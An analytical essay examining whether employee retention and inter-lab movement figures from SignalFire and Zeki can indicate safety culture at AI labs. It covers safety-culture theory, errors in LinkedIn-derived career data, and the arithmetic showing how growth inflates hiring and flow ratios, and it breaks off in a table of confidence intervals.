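# Can Employee Movement and Retention Data Indicate Safety Culture at AI Labs?

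## What safety culture is and why staff movement might reveal it

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for a small number of researchers and engineers, and data firms now publish figures on which labs keep these people and which lose them. Some commentators argue from these figures that a lab that keeps its engineers and attracts others from its rivals probably has a better safety culture than a lab that loses them, because employees see things outsiders cannot and have to give something up to act on what they see.

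The most quoted retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025): 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, offered several explanations, including the popularity of Anthropic's models with developers, the autonomy it gives researchers and its commitment to AI safety.

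A year earlier, Lazzaro (2024) had made the safety argument more directly in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, had just resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to do nearly the same job. Lazzaro took the move as a sign that a lab's safety record might come to matter in hiring, and argued that skilled people leave a company they think is on a dangerous path. But Leike worked on safety and gave his reason in public, whereas the 2025 figures cover engineers in general, most of whom gave no public reason.

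Economists call a preference inferred from what people choose, rather than from what they say, a revealed preference. An engineer who turns down a higher salary at a rival shows that she values something about her current job more than the extra money. Her choice does not show what that something is, which is the main reason it is hard to infer safety culture from staff movement.

The word "culture" can also mean different things. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) describes retention as "a culture report card", but it is referring to engineering culture: technical leadership, career growth and a healthy pace of work. Its closest reference to risk is "psychological safety", which usually means that staff can speak up without fear of punishment. That would help a lab handle hazards well, but it would also improve software work that has nothing to do with hazards.

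### Safety culture and safety climate

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. In *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. More broadly, safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with speed or profit. If a tester at an AI lab finds a worrying result a week before a launch, the lab's safety culture affects whether she reports it, whether her manager listens and whether the lab delays the launch.

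Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, gave the standard account of organisational culture. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014) divides it into three layers. Artefacts are what a visitor can observe, such as behaviour and procedures. Espoused values are the reasons the organisation gives for what it does. At the core are tacit assumptions, which members take for granted and rarely state. Schein gives the example of an American company that praises teamwork but rewards only individuals, because its members assume that only an individual can really be held accountable. To take an invented example, an AI lab might have a release checklist (an artefact), a published policy of putting safety first (an espoused value) and a tacit assumption that delay achieves nothing because a rival will release a similar system anyway. Under pressure, the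 lab would probably act on that assumption.

Uncovering these assumptions takes conversation. Schein describes a consultant who asks groups of workers which rules matter in their job, when it is acceptable to break one, and why. Their reasons reveal the assumptions. For example, workers in New York left off their safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they could not see. Schein also doubts that a whole organisation shares one set of safety assumptions, since executives, engineers and front-line operators each bring their own. A single score for a company of several thousand people may therefore average over groups that disagree.

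Safety climate is easier to measure than safety culture. It is what staff say in surveys about how much priority safety gets at their workplace, and these surveys are the usual way to measure safety culture. In *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, Judge, Mosher and Simpson credit the first formal definition to Dov Zohar, who tried a 40-item questionnaire in 20 Israeli industrial organisations in 1980. Companies where workers gave higher scores also tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) treats climate as a snapshot of the underlying culture and notes that many studies of "safety culture" use climate surveys. Climate also varies within a company. In *Multilevel model of safety climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) found meaningful differences between work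 groups in a single organisation, which they attributed to supervisors' discretion.

### Why outsiders cannot see either one

A researcher cannot run a climate survey without the company's help, because it needs answers from a large part of the staff. Studying culture requires even more access. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) matches methods to layers of culture: audits, observation and shadowing for behaviour; surveys, interviews and focus groups for conscious attitudes; and psychometric instruments for unconscious beliefs. It also states that "No composite measure of safety culture exists" and calls it unlikely that anyone will find one. IAEA assessors review documents and procedures on site, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes.

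AI labs offer outsiders much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments of the labs rest on public information, and that the details of how labs build, test and safeguard their systems remain largely opaque. The audits it proposes would include staff interviews, partly because a habit of cutting corners may come up only there. According to Lazzaro, OpenAI publicly presented Leike's team as vital but never gave it the resources it had promised. Insiders knew this before the public, which learned of it from journalists.

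Published safety policies do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which 12 companies set out how they manage severe risks, and 8 of the 12 scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The grades measure what companies have written down, Schein's stated values, so a lab's score depends on how thorough its document is, even if its habits are much better or worse than the document suggests. Broader scorecards such as the AI Safety Index have a similar limit wherever they rely on public material.

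This makes staff movement attractive as an indicator, since anyone can collect the traces it leaves. The IAEA's 1991 report supports using such traces, reasoning that attitudes are intangible but produce "tangible manifestations" that can serve as indicators. Yet its long appendix of questions for judging safety culture contains none about how many staff leave. The 1998 report lists symptoms of a weakening culture, including excessive overtime, overdue corrective actions and neglected paperwork, but not staff turnover. Turnover could still be a useful indicator, because the 1991 report invites readers to extend its questions, but anyone who adds it has to make the case for it. Without that case, they run the risk Brundage and colleagues describe, that auditors easily examine what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk.

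### The measures of staff movement

Published figures use several measures that sound alike and answer different questions. The examples below concern an imaginary lab.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The share of staff who leave in a period, usually a year | The lab starts the year with 1,000 staff and 120 of them leave: 12% |
| Retention rate | The share of a group of hires still employed after a fixed time | Of 200 people who joined in 2022, 160 are still there two years after joining: 80% |
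| Tenure | How long a person has worked, or did work, for an employer | An engineer joins in March 2022 and leaves in March 2025: three years |
| Arrivals-to-departures ratio | The number of people a company hires for each one who leaves | The lab hires 600 people while 120 leave: 5 to 1 |
| Flow ratio | Moves from lab A to lab B divided by moves from B to A | 40 people go from A to B and 5 go from B to A: 8 to 1 |

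SignalFire's 80% retention rate for Anthropic is the share of people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 and were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Nolan's article describes it as the rate for employees hired "over the last two years", which would be a different group, since many of them would have had only a few months to leave.

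The main published ratios of arrivals to departures come from Zeki Data, a British data firm. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the firm's 2025 ratios as 22 to 1 for Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 3 to 1 for Meta. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in spring 2023, and about two by summer 2026. SignalFire publishes a similar measure on a scale where 100 means one hire for each departure.

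Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what people use it to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, has high validity for weight but low validity for fitness. A confound is another cause that changes the measure and that readers can mistake for the thing they want to measure. If a lab's shares double in value, engineers may stay for the shares, which would raise retention without any change in how the lab treats risk.

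### From a career record to a safety culture

The step from movement figures to safety culture is really four steps, and each can go wrong separately.

1. The moves in the records really happened, and the records do not miss so many others that the picture changes.
2. The figure computed from those moves measures how willing people are to stay at a lab or to join it.
3. That willingness reflects what staff think of the employer, and not pay or circumstance.
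4. What they think concerns safety, and they know enough about safety at the lab to judge it.

The records come from sources such as public career profiles, which people update late or never. A lab's ratio of arrivals to departures can also rise without existing staff becoming any more willing to stay. If the lab doubles its hiring and departures stay the same, the ratio doubles.

Employees' motives for leaving are harder to establish. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan in 2026 that colleagues were leaving because of large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Cash and shares are plainly confounds. Low morale and frustration reflect opinions of the employer, but not obviously of its approach to safety. Frustration at falling behind could even be a sign of good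 safety culture, because a lab that delays releases for good safety reasons might lose the people who want to move faster. Five interviews cannot establish why everyone else left, but they do show that people can judge an employer on things other than risk.

Staff movement can reveal safety culture only if staff know how their lab handles safety. An engineer who works on speeding up training may know little about what the lab's safety tests found or who overruled whom before a release. Someone who does know, and is worried, may stay and object from inside, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" as opposed to "exit".

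The claim holds only if all four steps hold, so it can be doubtful even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step has an 80% chance of holding if the steps before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If any step fails, a lab's high retention is not evidence of either a good or a poor safety culture.

### Ranking labs, tracking one lab, and raising an alarm

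People who cite movement data in arguments about safety may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may provide no support for the others.

The most ambitious claim is that the data can rank labs by safety culture. This requires figures that are comparable across companies of different ages, sizes and pay structures, and an independent measure of safety culture to check the ranking against. The IAEA's 1998 report suggests a strict standard for such comparisons. It discusses comparing rule violations between nuclear operators with similar plants of similar age, allowing for differences in reporting. Anthropic, founded in 2021, and a research division inside Google are not similar in that sense. Even a correct ranking of safety cultures would not rank labs by danger, since *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cautions against treating the elements of a safety culture as parts with predictable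 effects on risk.

A more modest claim is that movement data can detect change within one lab. Comparing a lab with itself over time controls for whatever stays constant, such as its location or parent company, but not for other things that change over the same months. While DeepMind's ratio fell, the lab tightened its rules on publishing research and turned towards commercial work on Gemini, its main family of models, and rivals offered higher pay. Any of these could have lowered the ratio. To connect a fall with safety, a researcher would need a second series from the same lab, such as a climate survey repeated every year, and the two would have to move together while pay and hiring stayed steady.

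Movement data might also warn of a specific problem, but company-wide figures are nearly useless for this. If five members of a ten-person safety team resigned within a month from a lab with 2,000 staff, the team would lose half its members, but the lab's attrition for the year would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. More useful data would show who left, from which team, when, and what they said about it. Treating such a cluster as a warning would also require knowing how often similar clusters occur at labs where nothing is wrong, which means recording departures that were not followed by trouble as well as those that were.

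## How career records are collected and where they go wrong

To infer motives from staff movement, researchers need accurate and reasonably complete records of who moved. SignalFire takes its retention figures from self-reported LinkedIn profiles, and Zeki uses publicly available information. Neither works from the labs' payrolls. An engineer with no profile is missing from such data, and one who left in spring but updated her profile in autumn is still listed at her old lab for months. Many of these errors average out over thousands of people, but those that affect one lab more than another distort comparisons between labs.

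### The two datasets

SignalFire's Beacon AI platform tracks more than 650 million people and 80 million organisations. SignalFire's May 2025 retention comparison included only labs that had their own LinkedIn company page and had operated throughout 2023 and 2024. This ruled out newer labs such as xAI and DeepSeek, as well as Meta AI, which LinkedIn does not list separately from the rest of Meta. The 64% retention rate for Meta therefore covers the whole company, including advertising staff who have never worked on AI. SignalFire (2026) included xAI in a study of how the labs are staffed, but still could not separate Meta AI.

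The May 2025 rates cover all employees, including those in non-technical roles. At the AI labs, SignalFire's 2026 report puts recruiting and HR at 9.2% of staff, finance at 5.1% and legal at 2.3%. For the hiring ratios it published in August 2025, SignalFire used a narrower group of "engineers", meaning people whose job titles match standard roles such as software, infrastructure, data or machine-learning engineer. It left out managers and any title it considered ambiguous.

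Zeki's 2026 analysis is smaller and more specialised. According to Nolan, it follows 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, using data Zeki compiled in August 2026. It includes research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", and excludes managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and non-technical staff. Nolan notes that it may undercount because some people in these roles leave no public trace. Zeki's group probably matches the people who build AI models more closely than SignalFire's, which includes many ordinary software engineers, especially at Google and Meta.

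The two datasets may also share errors. *People Data For Sale* (2025), by the industry analyst Josh Bersin, describes how data firms combine public records, copies of public LinkedIn profiles and data from smaller vendors. If SignalFire and Zeki draw on the same profiles, they miss the same people, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys.

### One job move, from profile to statistic

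A hypothetical researcher joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, in 2021. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. In March 2025 she left for Anthropic, where she tests models for dangerous abilities under the title "member of technical staff". She has changed employers once, but a data firm has to get five things right to record that.

A researcher who leaves DeepMind still counts as an employee there until she edits her profile. Lightcast, a data firm, warns customers in *Self-Reported Nature of Profile Data* that titles and dates depend on users' own updates. People often update their profiles late, especially after a layoff, according to *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), which describes how Revelio Labs, another large data firm, turns profiles into employment statistics.

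Revelio Labs calls departures into unemployment, retirement or caregiving "silent exits" and considers them less likely to appear in online profiles. People who leave without a new job have much less reason to announce the change than people who start one. Profile data therefore probably miss more departures than arrivals, which makes retention look better than it is. Direct moves between labs are least affected, because a single edit records both the departure and the arrival.

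People also edit the jobs listed on their profiles after leaving them. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly copies of American LinkedIn profiles from 2020 to 2026. About one user in five had changed the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it, and in the technology sector nearly one in three had. The typical edit came more than four years after the job ended. The study covers wording, not dates, so it gives no reason to distrust retention rates, but it does suggest that old job descriptions are a less reliable way to identify safety staff. Compared with what people had written in 2022, their 2026 profiles overstated the use of AI terms in 2022 jobs by around 30%. Engineers could similarly add "safety" to an old job or delete it.

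Data firms use software to copy ("scrape") public profiles, and they revisit each profile only occasionally. In the data that Bloom and colleagues used, the median gap between copies was 60 days, and about a tenth of updates fell in gaps of more than four months. If the researcher waits three months to edit her profile and the firm copies it two months later, her March move enters the data in August. Any retention figure published in June would count her as still working at DeepMind.

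Scraper faults can also corrupt the records. In June and July 2024, the scraper behind this dataset cut off job descriptions for a significant fraction of profiles, which made it look as if thousands of people had deleted text. An analyst counting mentions of safety work would have seen the count drop at every lab at once.

Revelio Labs corrects for delay by comparing older and newer copies of a company's workforce data to learn how many moves are usually recorded late, then adding an estimate of the missing moves to recent months. This improves the totals but cannot identify who has left. Lightcast lets customers restrict some analyses to recently updated profiles, according to its *Profiles Methodology*. But Bloom and colleagues found that people who changed employer were about twice as likely to edit the entries for their old jobs around the time of the move as they had been a year earlier.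 A sample of recently updated profiles would therefore probably contain too many movers for a study of departures.

A firm that compiles career records has to decide which company each job belongs to. LinkedIn does this partly by searching profile text for company names, according to People Data Labs' *Exploring Employee Headcount Accuracy*. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* describes a system in which every subsidiary has its own identifier but counts as part of its parent company by default.

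Under that default, the Brain merger doesn't register as a job change, because the researcher works for Google throughout, but DeepMind is not counted as a separate employer. If the data firm treats DeepMind separately, the result depends on how she edited her profile. If she added Google DeepMind as a new job in 2023, she appears to have quit Google and joined DeepMind, although only her team's name changed. If she renamed her old job instead, she seems to have worked at DeepMind since 2021.

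This may affect one of the most striking trends in the published data, the fall in Zeki's ratio for DeepMind. The fall starts from a high in the second quarter of 2023, when the merger happened. If Zeki counted even some Brain staff as arrivals, that starting point is too high and the decline is exaggerated. Nolan's article mentions no adjustment for the merger. The end of the series is also uncertain because Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, before the third quarter ended.

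A similar question arises with AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper had since left DeepMind. But DeepMind also reassigned many of them, in some cases to Isomorphic Labs, another company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A move to Isomorphic counts as a departure only if the data firm treats the two companies as separate employers.

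Anthropic and OpenAI give the title "member of technical staff" to both researchers and engineers. Zeki includes people with this title. SignalFire drops ambiguous titles but does not say whether it drops this one. If it does, its figures for these two labs cover only the engineers who list a more conventional title, and those engineers may not be typical.

Job titles cause a worse problem for a study of safety culture, because a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities has the same title as a colleague who makes training faster. If half the safety staff left and the lab replaced them with product engineers, a count by title would show no change.

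Researchers could use a language model to estimate from job descriptions how much of each job is safety work, as long as staff write descriptions and do not rewrite them later. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) gave a language model descriptions of technical jobs, without the titles, and had it estimate how much of each job was coding. The averages ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers. Revelio Labs already infers occupations from skills, descriptions, connections and earlier titles, though a model that relies heavily on earlier titles might classify a new safety researcher by her previous work.

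**Reason for leaving.** A profile gives an end date but no cause, so resignations, dismissals and layoffs look the same in the data. Revelio Labs counts them all as outflows. Even with a company's own records, it can be hard to separate voluntary from forced departures. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that many employees at Meta's British offices were told they might lose their jobs and later that they would keep them, by which time they had started looking elsewhere. It also describes a senior engineer who began interviewing after Meta moved him or her to a data-labelling team against his or her wishes. Company records would show anyone who left in these circumstances as having resigned.

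### Why SignalFire and Zeki disagree about hiring

OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives SignalFire's arrivals-to-departures ratios, which are far lower than Zeki's. The last two columns below show 100 divided by each published ratio; neither firm has released these figures.

| Company | Hires per leaver, SignalFire (August 2025) | Hires per leaver, Zeki (2025) | Leavers per 100 hires, SignalFire | Leavers per 100 hires, Zeki |
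|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 | 37 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 | 46 | 18 |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 | 48 | 33 |
| Google | 1.17 | not given | 85 | not given |

The three companies in both datasets rank in the same order, but the gaps between them differ greatly. Anthropic's ratio is 23% higher than OpenAI's in SignalFire's data and almost four times as high in Zeki's. A reader who saw only SignalFire's figures would conclude that the two labs were fairly similar.

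This is partly because Zeki and SignalFire count different people. Zeki counts researchers and advanced engineers, while SignalFire counts people with standard engineering titles. A lab could easily be better at keeping one group than the other.

The two sources also cover different periods. SignalFire published in August 2025, so its figures cannot include the last months of that year. If Anthropic's hiring accelerated in the autumn, Zeki's ratio for the full year would be higher. Late profile updates do not explain the gap, because Zeki compiled its data more than seven months after the end of 2025. It had more time to pick up that year's leavers, which should have made its ratios lower than SignalFire's.

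Counting interns could substantially change a lab's ratio of arrivals to departures. Zeki excludes them, and SignalFire does not say whether it does. An intern who comes and goes within the period adds one arrival and one departure. Suppose a lab hires 100 permanent engineers and loses 5, a ratio of 20 to 1. If it also takes 50 interns for the summer and the data firm counts them, the lab has 150 arrivals and 55 departures, and the ratio drops to 2.7 to 1.

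By the same arithmetic, turning Zeki's published ratio into SignalFire's would take about 52 short stays per 100 other hires for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and about 29 for Meta. These numbers assume that Zeki and SignalFire agree on everything else, which they surely do not, and 52 interns per 100 other hires seems high. But short-term contractors would have the same effect, as would employees whom a data firm wrongly records as leaving and rejoining. A difference in definitions could therefore produce most of the gap without either data firm having made a mistake.

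Zeki's figure for Anthropic is also sensitive to missed departures because it rests on so few. If Zeki missed half of Anthropic's leavers, the true ratio would be 11 hires per leaver, not 22. Missing the same number of leavers per 100 hires at Meta would lower its ratio only from 3 to about 2.6. Together, the two datasets are decent evidence that Anthropic hired more technical people per leaver than OpenAI or Meta did in 2025, but poor evidence of how many more.

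### How profile data compare with official statistics

Revelio Labs has published the most detailed checks. Its US data cover about 104 million profiles, or 65% of the workforce, but over-represent office workers, large firms and city dwellers. After correcting for this, it compared its monthly changes in employment with those in the US government's payroll survey. It reports a correlation of 0.74 in one passage and 0.80 in another, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On the same comparison, data from the payroll company ADP, which uses actual pay records, have a correlation of 0.70.

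That is a good result for national trends, but two series can rise and fall together at different levels. Revelio Labs finds consistently lower rates of hiring and departures than the government's survey of job turnover, partly because it deliberately leaves out seasonal jobs and transfers between sites of the same company, which the government counts. Silent exits probably account for some of the remaining difference. An attrition rate calculated from profiles is therefore likely to be too low, and comparing it with a rate from another company's personnel records would make the company measured from profiles look better than it should.

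Reliable coverage rates by occupation are hard to find. Revelio Labs mentions 90% for engineers and 25% for nurses, but only as worked examples of how it counts each engineer it finds as 1.1 people and each nurse as 4. Two of its documents use the same 25% figure, one for nurses in Vermont and the other for nurses in Germany.

Other studies give a rough idea of who is missing. The World Bank, which uses LinkedIn data, notes that members tend to be more educated and to work in industries that rely on technology. In Britain, *Linking survey and LinkedIn data* found that having an account depends on employment, education and income. These findings suggest that staff at AI labs should be easy to find, but technical people are evidently not always well covered. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compared graduates in Revelio's data with a national survey of American graduates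 and found that Revelio's data had too few engineering majors and too many business and communications majors.

Errors in classifying occupations may be a bigger problem than gaps in coverage. An OECD study, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast's job advertisement data with official figures for Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The data matched the official figures considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. The study examined advertisements rather than career profiles, but data firms have to sort both by job title.

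None of these studies checks the records of an individual AI lab. Revelio Labs adjusts its counts for individual companies using outside benchmarks, such as the annual reports of publicly listed companies. The usual correction is unavailable for the groups in the published comparisons, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not listed in 2025, and Alphabet and Meta report figures for the whole company without separating out their AI researchers.

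### Which errors cancel when labs are compared

Missing profiles barely distort the ratio of arrivals to departures if they are equally common in both groups. If a lab hires 500 people and loses 100, and one in five people in each group has no profile, the data firm finds 400 arrivals and 80 departures, and the ratio is still 5 to 1.

Missing departures distort retention figures even when the same share is missing at every lab. If two labs keep 80% and 60% of their staff, and profiles miss a quarter of the departures at each, the recorded retention rates are 85% and 70%. The labs are still ranked correctly, but both look better than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15.

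Errors that affect only one lab do not cancel when labs are compared. The Brain merger distorts only DeepMind's record. Layoffs raise departures at Meta, and Meta AI has no LinkedIn page of its own, so its researchers are listed with the rest of Meta's much larger staff. Staff at a secretive lab may also keep sparser profiles than staff at a lab that encourages publication. These errors matter most when the gap between labs is small. If profiles missed one in ten of Anthropic's leavers and none of DeepMind's, Anthropic's true two-year retention would be just under 78%, and it would no longer lead DeepMind. Erasing its lead over OpenAI in the same way would require profiles to miss about four in ten of Anthropic's leavers, which is much less plausible.

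Late profile updates distort one lab's trend over time because they hide recent departures more than old ones. The latest figures for any lab are therefore the least trustworthy. Staff without profiles don't distort the trend if their share stays constant. For DeepMind, a safer series would begin in 2024, after people had updated their profiles to reflect the merger, and would leave out the most recent two quarters until those who left in them have had time to update theirs.

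## Hiring ratios between labs and the effect of growth

A fast-growing lab would look good on the two most quoted measures, hires per leaver and moves between pairs of labs, even if career records were perfect. It hires from everywhere, including rival labs, and has few leavers for those rivals to hire. The growth rates in Zeki's data make it possible to estimate the size of this effect.

### The published ratios

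Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* gives SignalFire's hiring ratios from May 2025. Anthropic gained 8.2 employees from OpenAI for each one it lost to OpenAI. The ratio was 10.6 to 1 with DeepMind and 2 to 1 with Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2025) wrote that engineers were "increasingly" more likely to move to Anthropic than the other way, but SignalFire published only one ratio for each pair of labs, which cannot show a trend.

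SignalFire wrote that some of the imbalance was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" while DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team that was "ripe for movement". It still found the scale of the shift striking, and it did not estimate how much of the ratio these differences explain.

According to Zeki's figures from August 2026, which Nolan reported, the number of researchers and engineers has grown since 2022 by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. In the same figures, DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in 2026.

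Zeki also found that, of the people who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These percentages count moves in only one direction, so they cannot be used to calculate flow ratios. They do show that a company can attract people without being especially good at keeping them. Meta drew almost as many of DeepMind's leavers as Anthropic did, although it had the lowest retention rate in SignalFire's comparison (a rate that covers all of Meta, not just its AI staff).

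### How growth raises the arrivals-to-departures ratio

Suppose a lab starts the year with N staff, hires H people and loses L. Its attrition, s, is L divided by N. Its growth, g, is the net gain, H − L, divided by N. The lab has to hire enough people to replace its leavers and to supply its growth, so H = L + gN. Dividing both sides by L gives the ratio of arrivals to departures, R:

R = H / L = 1 + g / s

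A lab with 1,000 staff that loses 100 and grows by 20% has to hire 300 people, so its ratio of hires to departures is 3. If it raises more money and decides to grow by 50% instead, it hires 600 and the ratio doubles to 6, even though its staff are no more willing to stay than before.

SignalFire's August 2025 report calls this ratio a signal of "both engineering demand and internal retention". The ratio does reflect both, but a single number cannot separate them. OODA Loop cautions against expecting established companies such as Meta and Google to grow as fast as young ones. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had too few employees and too short a history to assess their retention. It named Meta "Best in Show" for hiring two engineers for every one who left over the past year.

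Where growth is known, rearranging the formula gives attrition as s = g / (R − 1). The last two columns of the table are calculated from Zeki's figures, but Zeki has not published these calculations. They are based on the assumption that each lab's average growth since 2022 also applied in the period its ratio covers.

| Lab | Growth per year | Arrivals-to-departures ratio | Implied attrition | Ratio if the lab grew 27% a year |
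|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 7% | 4.7 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 21% | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 2 |

If Anthropic had grown only as fast as DeepMind, with the same attrition, its ratio would have been about 4.7 instead of 22, so most of the 22 comes from growth. Anthropic would still have led OpenAI by about two to one, because its implied attrition is a third of OpenAI's. For comparison, SignalFire found in 2026 that about 9% of engineers left each year at 12 large technology companies.

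The attrition estimates are rough. If OpenAI's growth slowed to 60% in 2025, its implied attrition would be 13%, not 21%. Growth would have had to slow to about 34% for OpenAI to match Anthropic's 7%, which seems unlikely for a company that had been nearly doubling every year. Dividing by headcount at the start of the year also inflates both figures, since some of the people who left had joined during the year. Measured against average headcount, attrition would be about 4% at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI.

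Growth can also lower attrition itself, because new employees have had little time to leave. At 152% a year, a company doubles in size about every nine months, so at least half its staff joined within the last nine months. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated Anthropic's median tenure at roughly nine months in November 2026. He based this on the company's age and growth, not on staff records, so his estimate does not independently confirm the calculation above.

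### The flow ratio that growth would predict

Growth also affects moves between two labs, because a lab that hires more people will normally hire more from its rivals. To estimate the effect, we can assume that people who leave a lab have no preferred employer, so each employer hires them in proportion to its share of all hiring.

Two hypothetical labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year. Lab A has 1,000 staff, loses 100 and hires 200. Lab B has 500 staff, loses 50 and hires 400. Employers across the field hire 2,000 people in total, so B does 20% of the hiring and A does 10%. At those shares, B hires 20 of A's leavers and A hires 5 of B's. The flow ratio is 4 to 1 in B's favour, although staff are equally likely to leave either lab and nobody prefers B.

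In general, if all employers together hire T people, the expected number of moves from A to B is L(A) × H(B) / T. For moves from B to A it is L(B) × H(A) / T. Dividing the first by the second removes T:

Expected flow ratio from A to B = [H(B) / L(B)] / [H(A) / L(A)] = R(B) / R(A)

In the example, R is 8 for lab B and 2 for lab A, so the formula gives 4. Headcount does not appear in the formula because a larger lab has more people who might leave but also hires more at the same rates of growth and attrition, and the two effects cancel out. DeepMind's slower growth can therefore explain a lopsided ratio, but its size, which SignalFire mentioned in its caveat, does not by itself explain one.

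For moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Zeki's ratios predict 22 / 5.7, or about 3.9 to 1, and SignalFire's ratios predict 2.68 / 2.18, or about 1.2 to 1. SignalFire reported a flow ratio of about 8 to 1, which is roughly twice the first prediction and more than six times the second.

The lower prediction is probably too low. Interns and short-term contractors, if SignalFire counts them, pull every lab's ratio towards 1 and make the labs look alike. Combining SignalFire's ratio of 2.68 with Zeki's growth rate would also mean that Anthropic lost people equal to 90% of its starting headcount in a year, which is very hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own finding that 80% of Anthropic's hires stayed for two years. But the prediction of 3.9 could be too high. If Zeki missed half of Anthropic's few leavers and none of OpenAI's, it drops to 1.9.

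### How much of the ratio is preference

The prediction of 3.9 already contains some of the preference that the flow ratio is meant to measure. R depends on attrition, and staff who like their employer are less likely to leave. A popular lab also finds it easier to hire, which raises its growth. Dividing 8 by 3.9 and treating only the remaining factor of 2 as preference would therefore understate that preference.

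To isolate the effect of growth, we can assume that every lab had 14% attrition but kept its own growth rate. The predicted ratio of moves to Anthropic to moves in the other direction would then be about 1.5 to 1 for OpenAI and about 4 to 1 for DeepMind. Any attrition rate between 7% and 21% gives similar results. SignalFire's "hot new startup" caveat therefore explains much of the DeepMind ratio but little of the OpenAI one.

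On Zeki's figures, OpenAI's ratio of 8.2 is the product of about 1.5 for growth, 2.6 for the difference in attrition and 2.1 for everything else. The attrition factor may reflect how staff feel about the two labs, but it may also reflect other reasons people leave one more often than the other, such as pay or the timing of share grants. The last factor reflects where people go when they leave.

People who left OpenAI may have gone to Anthropic in such numbers because they preferred its safety policies, products or pay. Differences in recruiting could also explain the imbalance, whereas the labs' similar work and shared city would increase moves in both directions. According to Tom's Hardware, nearly 20% of new hires at AI labs came from six large technology companies, including 5.4% from the parts of Google that do not work on AI. If OpenAI filled more of its jobs from such companies while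 Anthropic concentrated on people with experience at rival labs, more people would move to Anthropic than to OpenAI even if engineers liked both labs equally. Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI, so OpenAI's staff were more likely to have former colleagues at Anthropic who could recommend them.

The periods also differ. SignalFire published its flow ratios in May 2025 without saying which months they cover, while Zeki's ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI cover all of 2025. The mismatch matters most for DeepMind because its ratio fell from 12 in 2023 to 2 in 2026. Dividing Anthropic's ratio of 22 by DeepMind's 2023 ratio gives a predicted flow of 1.8 to 1, while using the 2026 ratio gives 11 to 1, almost exactly what SignalFire reported. The formula could therefore explain nearly all of the imbalance or very little of it, depending on DeepMind's ratio during the months SignalFire's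 data covers.

### Why the ratios need counts

SignalFire did not publish the number of moves behind its flow ratios, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. Suppose eight engineers moved from one lab to another and one moved back. A second return would cut the ratio from 8:1 to 4:1. If 800 had moved and 100 had returned, one more return would lower it only to 7.9:1.

The decimals that Tom's Hardware gives rule out the very smallest counts. If 8.2 is one number of people divided by another, the smallest numbers that fit are 41 moves to Anthropic and 5 back. For DeepMind's 10.6 they are 53 and 5. The real numbers could be these or many times larger, and the difference matters:

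| Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic | Moves back | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 5 | 8.2 | about 3 to 27 |
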